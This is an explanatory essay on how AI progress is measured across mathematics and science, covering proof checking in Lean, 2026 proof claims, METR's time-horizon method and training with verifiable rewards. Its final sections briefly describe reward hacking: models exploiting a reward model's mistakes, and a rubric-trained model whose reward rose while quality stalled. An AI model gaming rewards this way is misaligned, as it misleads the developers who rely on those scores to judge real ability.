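ReplicationBench splits each paper into tasks, such as deriving a formula or analysing a set of observations, and compares the agent's results with the published ones. An early mistake can make every later step wrong, which is one reason scores on long tasks tend to be much lower than exam scores.

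UnivEARTH shows how much a low score can depend on a single step. Its 140 questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score 50%, but the agents scored 33%. Their code failed to run 58% of the time. If every failure counted as a wrong answer, the agents were right on about 79% of the questions where their code ran (33% out of 42%). They had more trouble with the software for handling satellite data than with the questions, and newer models may have largely overcome that kind of problem.

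All of these scores are old by the standards of the field. The BixBench figure comes from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024. An example from mathematics shows why such scores should not be treated as current. The same Stanford HAI chapter described long-standing conjectures of the mathematician Paul Erdős as "well beyond current capabilities", but on 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved one of them, the unit distance conjecture.

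### Mathematics before the open problems

In 2021 OpenAI gave a model and children aged nine to 12 the same school arithmetic test. The children scored 60% and the model 55%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math*. In 2025 an OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs. That was a gold-medal score, and 26 of the 630 human contestants did better, according to Scientific American.

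FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, contains several hundred new problems written by mathematicians, some at research level. Each has an answer that a computer can check, such as a very large number. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, and Epoch AI allows the program 30 seconds to run. Requiring such answers makes grading automatic and lucky guesses unlikely, but it excludes problems that ask for a proof. The best models solved under 2% of the problems in November 2024, and by December 2025 GPT-5.2 solved about 40% of those in the three easier tiers. During 2026 OpenAI turned to open problems because its existing mathematics benchmarks had saturated, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

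First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, used ten problems that eleven mathematicians had solved in their own research but never published. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro, confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two held up. OpenAI thought that five or six proofs by a model it was still training were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them.

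### What a proof checker guarantees

Experts had to read those proofs to find out which were right. A proof checker can do this automatically. Most current projects use Lean, a programming language in which a person or a model writes out a theorem and every step of its proof.

A small program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from axioms (basic assumptions) and from theorems it has already accepted. The test is the same however the proof was produced, so if a language model generates a hundred wrong arguments, the kernel will reject them all. Since the kernel could have a bug, programmers have written versions in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that two versions are unlikely to share a mistake.

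If Lean's kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem as stated in the code follows from the axioms. But the code may state the wrong theorem. If somebody wants to prove a fact about all even numbers above 2 but types a condition that no number can satisfy, any claim about numbers that meet the condition is true because there are none, and Lean will accept a one-line proof.

The axioms need checking too. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a very short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result that took mathematicians over 350 years. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) traces the false proof to a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a piece at an impossibly distant position, the function's definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore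 prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which any statement follows. The proof relied on a command that trusts compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean records that trust as an extra axiom, which anyone who printed the list of axioms would have seen.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of 2026 passed all of these checks. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which takes complex numbers (numbers with a real and an imaginary part) as inputs. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the prime numbers are spread about as evenly as they could be.

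Progress on the Riemann hypothesis can be measured by how close to 1/2 the real parts of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros are proved to lie. Mathematicians had long known that these real parts are between 0 and 1, but they could rule out zeros only in a region near 1 that narrows as the imaginary part grows. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that in October 2026 an OpenAI model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude.

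The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is about 17 million lines of Lean. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, certified the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says they used several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations also confirmed that the proof relied on no extra assumptions.

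The formal statement of the hypothesis was unusually easy to trust because nobody could have shaped it to fit a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it for Mathlib more than a year before anybody had a proof. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved that statement.

The certificate doesn't show how much of the credit belongs to the AI. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered it towards a promising approach, but he says it far outpaced him near the end. Nobody yet fully understands the argument, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the Clay Mathematics Institute hasn't decided whether to award its $1 million prize. Jonathan Keating, an Oxford mathematician, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that OpenAI's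 October proof combined many familiar ideas. His first impression was that Alpöge and Claude's proof works quite differently.

### When the theorem and the description differ

Two other results from 2026 show why someone still has to read the statement. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, in which case Lean has checked only one.

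In October OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists reviewed it. In November the committee accepted the proof and released the Lean code.

This is usually described as half of a Millennium Prize problem; the other half, the "mass gap", is still open. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, disputes that description in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*. Physicists can approximate the theory on a grid and then make the grid finer. A compactness argument shows that some sequence of these approximations approaches a limit, but it may establish very little about the limit. The official prize statement excludes such a proof unless it also establishes further properties, which Woit says OpenAI hasn't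 done. His objection doesn't make the theorem false, but it does mean that counting it as half of a Millennium problem may be too generous.

### How many problems did the model try?

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It withdrew three the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, and it revised 14 others. None of the three had a Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had one. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

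A list of successes doesn't show how reliable a model is, because it leaves out the number of attempts. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding all the solutions at roughly $2,000. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that it gave no figure for failures. Noam Brown of OpenAI confirmed that some attempts had failed, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

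The October release does have a denominator, of about 4,000 problems. Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, but this is only a rough success rate because some families record partial progress, and the model may have solved other problems that OpenAI didn't consider significant enough to publish.

Counting the failures also raises the time spent per result. OpenAI says an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. If every failed attempt took as long, the 4,000 attempts took 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each family of results. That is still very little time for problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

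Results also depend on the number of tries at each problem. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on one try has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent tries. With a proof checker, a developer can discard the failed tries without reading them. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that most of the October results took a single prompt. Sutherland told Scientific American that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can run the model themselves, a remark that Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* repeats.

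Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the 4,000 were mostly famous or mostly obscure. Some of the questions were so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model proposed them itself. A model that picks its own questions could have a much higher success rate than one that takes questions from mathematicians.

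### Checking proofs that people already had

AI has also translated existing mathematics into Lean on a larger scale than was possible before. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems. People wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal, according to Anthropic's technical report.

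The company Axiom Math has done something similar with the Stacks Project, a large reference work on algebra and geometry. UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project* reports that the company's agents turned about 7,654 pages into 16 million lines, or around 2,100 lines a page. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is only 129 pages long, which would make the Lean version about 100,000 lines a page. Wiles could cite decades of other people's work, much of which Claude also had to prove.

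These projects measure how well AI can turn known arguments into code. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human effort to do this for Fermat's Last Theorem, compiled Anthropic's proof and said we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Such proofs can still help future work, because a larger library of checked results makes new proofs easier to check.

### Specialised and general-purpose systems in the natural sciences

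Most of the 2026 results in mathematics came from general-purpose models or closely related ones. In the natural sciences, specialised systems have produced most of the best-tested gains. AlphaFold 2 only predicts protein structures, and GraphCast only predicts the weather.

Scientific AI models don't have to be large to perform well. GPN-Star, a genomics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion, according to Stanford HAI. MSA Pairformer, with 111 million parameters, beat the previous leading methods on ProteinGym, a benchmark for predicting the effects of mutations. Either model would add very little to a count of models weighted by training compute.

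General-purpose models do better on exams and in work that involves reading, planning and coding. Google's AI Co-scientist, which runs on Gemini, suggested existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia, and laboratory tests supported some of its suggestions. In chemistry, a system called ChemAgents used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to run a robotic laboratory. Stanford HAI still counts only a handful of agent systems with results confirmed in real experiments, such as five new porous materials from a system called MOFGen.

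The two kinds of system increasingly work together. One materials assistant pairs a language model with separate networks that predict a material's properties.

### Are AI-proposed materials new?

A new theorem is easy to recognise once somebody has checked the statement, but a new material is harder to recognise, as a dispute that began in 2023 shows.

That November, Google DeepMind reported that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystal structures, 381,000 of which it considered the most stable. Researchers judge stability by comparing a structure's calculated energy with that of every known combination of materials with the same ingredients. If none has lower energy, the structure shouldn't break down into something else. As evidence, DeepMind noted that other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

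On the same day, a group at Berkeley described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that chose recipes, mixed powders, heated them and analysed the products with X-rays. The group reported that the lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, a success rate of 71%, and described the compounds as new.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample of GNoME's list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful at once. Many were small variations on known materials, and some contained radioactive elements so scarce that the compounds were unlikely to be used. Cheetham and Seshadri also objected to calling an entry a material before anyone had shown that it had any function.

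The A-Lab drew a more specific criticism from a group that included Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop. The calculations behind its targets put every atom in a fixed place, but in many real crystals two kinds of metal atom share the same sites at random. The calculations treat the ordered version as a new compound even if chemists have known the mixed version for years, and the two can have very similar X-ray patterns. The critics concluded that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known mixed compounds, and that the A-Lab had made no new materials.

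The Berkeley group accepted that a person could have analysed the samples better, but said it aimed to show that a laboratory could run itself. That seems a fair defence of the robot, but the critics have the stronger case against calling the materials "new". The 381,000 structures are best read as predictions that still need testing. A chart that counted them as discoveries would make materials science look like the fastest-moving field in AI.

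### From a laboratory result to a medicine

Making a compound and confirming its structure takes days or weeks, but showing that a drug helps people takes years, even if AI finds the molecule quickly.

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine began the project in 2019, used AI to choose a protein to target and to design a molecule that blocks it, and had a candidate ready for further testing by early 2021. In a later trial, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, patients on the highest dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air at the end of the trial than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This was encouraging, but each of those two groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety.

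The rentosertib results appeared in a journal in 2025, about six years after the project started and four years after the AI had done most of its part. The drug still needed a Phase 3 trial, the large test that regulators normally require before approval. According to Stanford HAI, clinical trials are still expensive and take several years, so a count of approved AI-designed drugs will mostly reflect what AI could do long before the approvals.

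## Comparing the pace of progress across domains

Exam scores, chess ratings and drug trials can each measure progress within a domain, but they have no common unit, so comparing them can't show which domain is progressing faster. For example, a gain of ten percentage points on a chemistry exam can't be ranked against a gain of ten chess rating points.

Long trends within one domain have the same problem. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that researchers replace each saturated benchmark with a harder one, and nobody can join the old and new scores into a single line.

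METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed human working time as a common scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

### How to calculate a time horizon

According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR starts by timing hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. The professionals earned extra for speed or success and had at most eight hours, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re.

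METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, METR multiplies the times together and takes the cube root, which gives 60 minutes. The ordinary average would be 70 minutes, because the slowest person has more influence on it.

Each model then attempts every task six times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the model's chance of success from the length of the task:

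P = 1 / (1 + exp(β × log₂(t / h)))

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithm is the number of doublings between h and t. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and P is 50%. The formula has the same form as Elo's, with the task in place of the opponent.

METR chooses the values of h and β that best match the model's results. Suppose they are 60 minutes and 0.6, which is about the average slope for METR's original tasks. The curve then predicts these success rates:

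| Task length for people | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

This model's 50% time horizon is an hour, but its 80% time horizon is only 12 minutes, so any quoted time horizon should include its success rate.

A model's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as how long the model can work on its own. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with a 50% success rate may still consistently succeed or fail on particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

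### The trend in software

Time horizons grew from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. Over that period they doubled roughly every seven months.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. The time horizon had doubled every 131 days from 2023 onwards (confidence interval 107 to 161 days), or every 89 days if only models from 2024 onwards are counted.

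The horizons of individual models are much less certain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from just under three hours to just over 12. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The best models were succeeding at most of the tasks, so estimates at the upper end depended on a few long ones. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it thought would take them at least eight hours. In May 2026 it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

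METR then added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The January estimate was a shorter doubling time of 89 days, or 2.9 months, so the November figure is no evidence that progress sped up during 2026. The two estimates also use different tasks.

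METR's error bars have usually spanned about a factor of two in each direction, and more for the strongest models. Even a factor of two would put the 27-hour figure between about 14 and 54 hours.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. If METR's human times were all double their true values, every horizon would double too, but the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several ways of handling errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, their times would understate the difficulty of those tasks, which could distort the doubling time too.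 This possible bias remains untested because METR hasn't released the necessary data.

### Nine benchmarks from other domains

All of these estimates come from software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks, using published scores instead of new experiments. It kept the logistic curve but allowed for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, and it fitted each trend only to models that had set a new high.

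Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon and the slope of the curve. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and looked for the horizon at which the curve would predict the actual score.

This shortcut can produce large errors. On a benchmark with equal numbers of 5-minute, 20-minute and 80-minute tasks, a model that gets half of them right has a horizon of 20 minutes whatever the slope. But a model that gets 80% right has a horizon of about 136 minutes if the slope is 0.6 and only about 79 minutes if it is 1.2. METR saw this kind of error when it tried the shortcut on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems for which it also had finer data. The slope there was much steeper than 0.6, so the shortcut overestimated the best models' horizons.

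Some of the human times were also rough estimates. For a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, one researcher estimated how a contestant should divide three hours among 15 questions. For OSWorld, in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, METR took the times from human demonstrations and increased them to account for the 28% of tasks that people failed.

The table shows METR's findings. The horizons are for 2025 models and are long out of date, so the differences between domains are more useful than the horizons themselves.

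| Domain | 50% time horizon in 2025 | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, contest mathematics and code | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubled every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar, but about two years behind |
| Self-driving | Based on the time between failures | 0.6 doublings a year |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful estimate | No meaningful estimate |

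The time horizon for software was doubling every four months, which multiplies it by eight in a year. The horizon for self-driving, which METR measured using data on Tesla's driver-assistance software, was doubling only 0.6 times a year, which multiplies it by 1.5. Computer use was improving about as fast as software, but its horizon was 50 times shorter, a gap that takes just under two years to close at four months per doubling. METR found no domain where growth was clearly slower than exponential.

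The method worked poorly for video, where METR used the length of the video instead of the time a person would need, and length barely predicted difficulty. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for those of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes, which is a very poor measure of its ability. A question about a long film may require finding only two or three moments, and METR suspected that irrelevant footage was hiding the effect of length. It therefore ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, whose labels mark the parts of each video needed for the answer, but the length of those parts also made little or no difference.

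On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price was not significantly related to whether OpenAI's o1 model succeeded. METR had expected a relationship, since more expensive jobs should generally take longer, and couldn't explain the result. On GPQA Diamond, questions that took longer were harder for weaker models, but this relationship faded as scores approached the maximum. METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for more than half of the models, doubling the task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

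None of the nine benchmarks covered games or laboratory work, and it isn't obvious how to include them. In chess, the clock largely determines how long a game lasts, and people can't beat Stockfish however long they think, so there is no human completion time to measure for that task. In a laboratory, researchers spend many of their hours waiting for cells to grow or reactions to finish. METR also notes that the benchmarks hardly cover the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

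The choice of benchmarks may also make progress look more uniform than it is. Researchers tend to build tests for domains where they expect improvement, and they prefer tasks that are cheap to run and score. METR had only one domain with a very short horizon, so it couldn't tell whether such domains usually catch up or stagnate.

Later estimates for other domains are sparse. In a post on the limits of its work, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Its software estimate for the same model was about two hours, roughly 60 times longer. The comparison uses a single household task, but it suggests the gaps between domains were still very large in late 2025.

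### Whether every doubling is an equal step

The time horizon puts domains on a common scale of human time, but equal steps on that scale may not be equal steps in ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has equal units of capability. Temperature has equal units, since a rise from 10 to 11 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 21. We only need the order of two models to know which is better, but we need to compare the sizes of the steps to know whether progress is speeding up or is faster in one domain than in another.

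METR's figures show that hours are not equal units of ability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours, a gain of 6.7 hours. If each hour represented the same amount of ability, this one release would have been a bigger advance than all previous progress combined.

Treating each doubling as equal is more plausible, but still an assumption. Lewis notes that the time horizon rises roughly exponentially with a model's total score on METR's tasks, so the same results could appear as a steep curve or a fairly straight line, depending on which is plotted. The Epoch Capabilities Index climbs in roughly a straight line. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on that index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. If that is right, the index and the time horizon show the same progress on two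 scales.

Agreement between the two measures may also be weaker evidence than it looks. Test designers choose tasks that distinguish between the models available at the time, and Lewis suggests that the acceleration both measures showed in 2024 could come partly from changes in the tests. METR acknowledges that it mostly writes tasks that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two.

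Comparisons between domains have another weakness, because the slope β varies. Suppose models in two domains improve from 50% to 60% success on an hour-long task. With a slope of 0.6, the time horizon rises from 60 minutes to about 96. With a slope of 0.25, the lowest that METR accepts, it rises to about 185 minutes. The second domain appears to advance much faster because task length has less to do with difficulty there, even though success on the hour-long task improved by the same amount in both.

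The best defence of METR's time-horizon measure is that it can be useful without measuring ability in equal units. Someone deciding which work to give a model cares about how much human time it can replace. The trend also covers several orders of magnitude, so it would hold despite large errors in any one estimate. This defence seems right for the software trend, but it doesn't justify all the conclusions people often draw from comparing domains. Software horizons grew by three doublings a year and self-driving horizons by 0.6 doublings. It is reasonable to conclude that software was advancing faster on this measure, but not that ability in software was growing five times as fast.

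### Benchmark tasks and everyday work

Even if the scale were perfect, the tasks might be unlike real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are contrived and that METR timed too few people, from too narrow a group. METR had already listed many of the differences between its tasks and real work. A computer can score every task, no task involves working with or against other agents, and mistakes rarely have lasting consequences. Models did worse on METR's messier tasks, and their results fell substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of relying on automatic tests.

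The November 2026 report added tasks that demand more judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but a 27-hour horizon on tasks with checkable answers doesn't extend to all research work.

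Naam makes a more direct comparison, using data on how AI companies use their own models. At an 80% success rate, agents could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from capability indices and METR's chart were 41 and 33 times longer. Naam also found that the gap was growing.

Part of this gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who already knows it may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of about three or four times. Companies' internal tasks can also be ambiguous or impossible, but Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for this, so it probably explains little of the rest.

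If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would mainly delay the forecasts by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest pace. Whether the gap is growing, as Naam claims, is therefore more important than its current size.

The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) suggest that the answer depends heavily on the success rate. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives rough time horizons:

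| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, somewhat slower than METR's 3.6 months. At 80% success, it hardly changed. Naam's finding of very slow growth may therefore apply mostly to reliable performance. The 80% figures are especially rough because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than those in either group.

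METR warns that its own 80% estimates have the same weakness. Its curve has only two parameters, so better results on very long tasks can flatten it and lower the 80% horizon, even if the model does no worse on short tasks. In March, METR (2026) estimated that its published 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, although it couldn't rule out anything from no change to 50% longer. The 80% figure still matters to people who need reliable help, and some tasks aren't worth automating until a model succeeds at least 98% of the time.

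In OpenAI's data, agents' success rates also differ widely across the company's own research tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35% of those involving launching them, and 25% of those involving writing the code that serves models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These are success rates rather than time horizons, so if writing code for serving models usually takes people longer than monitoring a training run, some of the difference comes from task length.

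## Why some domains advance faster than others

Researchers have proposed five main reasons why AI advances faster in some domains than in others: a program can check answers easily, a lot of data already exists, a simulator can stand in for the real world, customers will pay for results, and many researchers work on the problem. Code has all five, so researchers can't tell from its rapid progress which of them matter, and domains with only some of them are more informative.

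The marks in this table are rough judgements, and knowing the outcomes made them easier to assign. This is a reason to distrust any pattern that looks too neat.

| Domain | Cheap checking | Existing data | Good simulator | Demand | Attention | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Fast, 2015–2017 |
| Competition mathematics | Yes | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes | Fast since 2024 |
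| Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fast since 2024 |
| Protein structure | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Fast, 2018–2020 |
| Weather | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Fast since about 2022 |
| Robots handling objects | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Slow |
| Wet-laboratory biology | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Slow |
| Management | No | Partly | No | Yes | No | Unknown |

Commercial demand explains the least about why some domains advance faster. Go programs improved quickly though hardly anybody needed one. Progress has been slower on a robot that could clean a kitchen, which companies would pay a great deal for. Despite years of heavy investment, self-driving improved much more slowly than software by METR's estimate. Demand may mostly affect where developers spend money once a method works.

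Work on Go, protein structure and weather suggests that a field can advance quickly in two ways. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, but the rules of Go let it simulate play and score every finished game exactly. AlphaFold 2 learned from roughly 170,000 protein structures and GraphCast from 40 years of weather records, data that other people had spent decades collecting. Those data also made checking easy, because a program could compare a prediction with a measurement that the model hadn't seen. Robotics and laboratory biology have neither enough of the right data nor an easy way to score new attempts.

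Attention is hard to separate from the other causes because researchers move to domains where methods have started to work. Robotics shows that attention isn't enough, but it seems to help. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability. Progress sped up on three, all centred on programming and mathematics, around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024. The fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, although a program scores it too. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't trained models for its unusual conditions, which allow five attempts and no outside tools. However, WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed an acceleration.

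### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to the ease of verifying the result. Five properties make training easier: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, similarly argues that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts and get an automatic score for each.

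Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards turns such a check into training. *DeepSeek-R1* describes the procedure for R1-Zero, DeepSeek's early version of the model. At each step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each, and a program rewarded the correct ones. The training procedure then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the whole group of 16:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

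If four of sixteen answers earn a reward of 1 and the other twelve earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, ignoring a separate reward for format. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more probable and those in the others less probable, so nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is about +3.9, so a rare success has more influence.

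When a model is trained by comparing its answers to a question in groups of 16, it learns nothing if all 16 are wrong, because none is better than the group average. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 tries would get a correct answer in only about one group in 625. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes automatic checks as less noisy than human preferences, but notes that successes can be rare. Pre-training helps by making useful attempts more likely. DeepSeek benefited from both automatic checks and existing data, because its base model had already read a large amount of mathematics and code.

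R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. A program scored about 5.3 million of its answers during that training, close to the 4.9 million games AlphaGo Zero played in its first full run. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Berkeley, tried to make 58 compounds in 17 days. At that rate, the lab would need more than 4,000 years to make 5.3 million attempts.

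The speed of a check also matters, even when a computer can do all of it. Tests can distinguish working software repairs from broken ones, but DeepSeek found them too slow to run on millions of attempts, so it did little reinforcement learning on software engineering. It reported no large improvement over its previous model on those tasks.

### Training on work that is hard to score

DeepSeek had no program that could judge writing or general conversation, so it trained a reward model on pairs of answers that its earlier language model had compared. It used the reward model's scores late in training. The table shows two stages of training for the final DeepSeek-R1. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard test chat answers and use a language model as the judge.

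| Test | Stage focused on checkable tasks | Stage that added preference rewards |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 50.1 → 55.8 | 62.1 → 87.6 |
| ArenaHard | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

Each kind of reward mostly improved scores on the tasks closest to what it rewarded. The chat scores may overstate the improvement, because DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to produce the preference data. DeepSeek limited preference rewards to the last 400 training steps, since longer training could lead the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes, which is known as *reward hacking*.

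A newer approach, which later papers trace to *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), replaces the overall preference with a checklist, or rubric. For a medical question, the rubric might require the answer to name a drug's main side effect and say when to see a doctor. A language model checks the answer against each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found that training a model with a fixed rubric stopped improving its short stories within a few hundred steps, although the reward kept rising. They instead asked a copy of the original model to compare pairs of stories, since recognising the better of two stories is easier than writing a good one. They also added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the weight. The model kept improving past 1,000 steps, and people preferred its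 stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, a lead of about 150 Elo points. Its score on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, rose by 14.6%. This is good evidence that models can keep improving at subjective work with long training, but this model had only four billion parameters and may have had far more room to improve than a frontier model.

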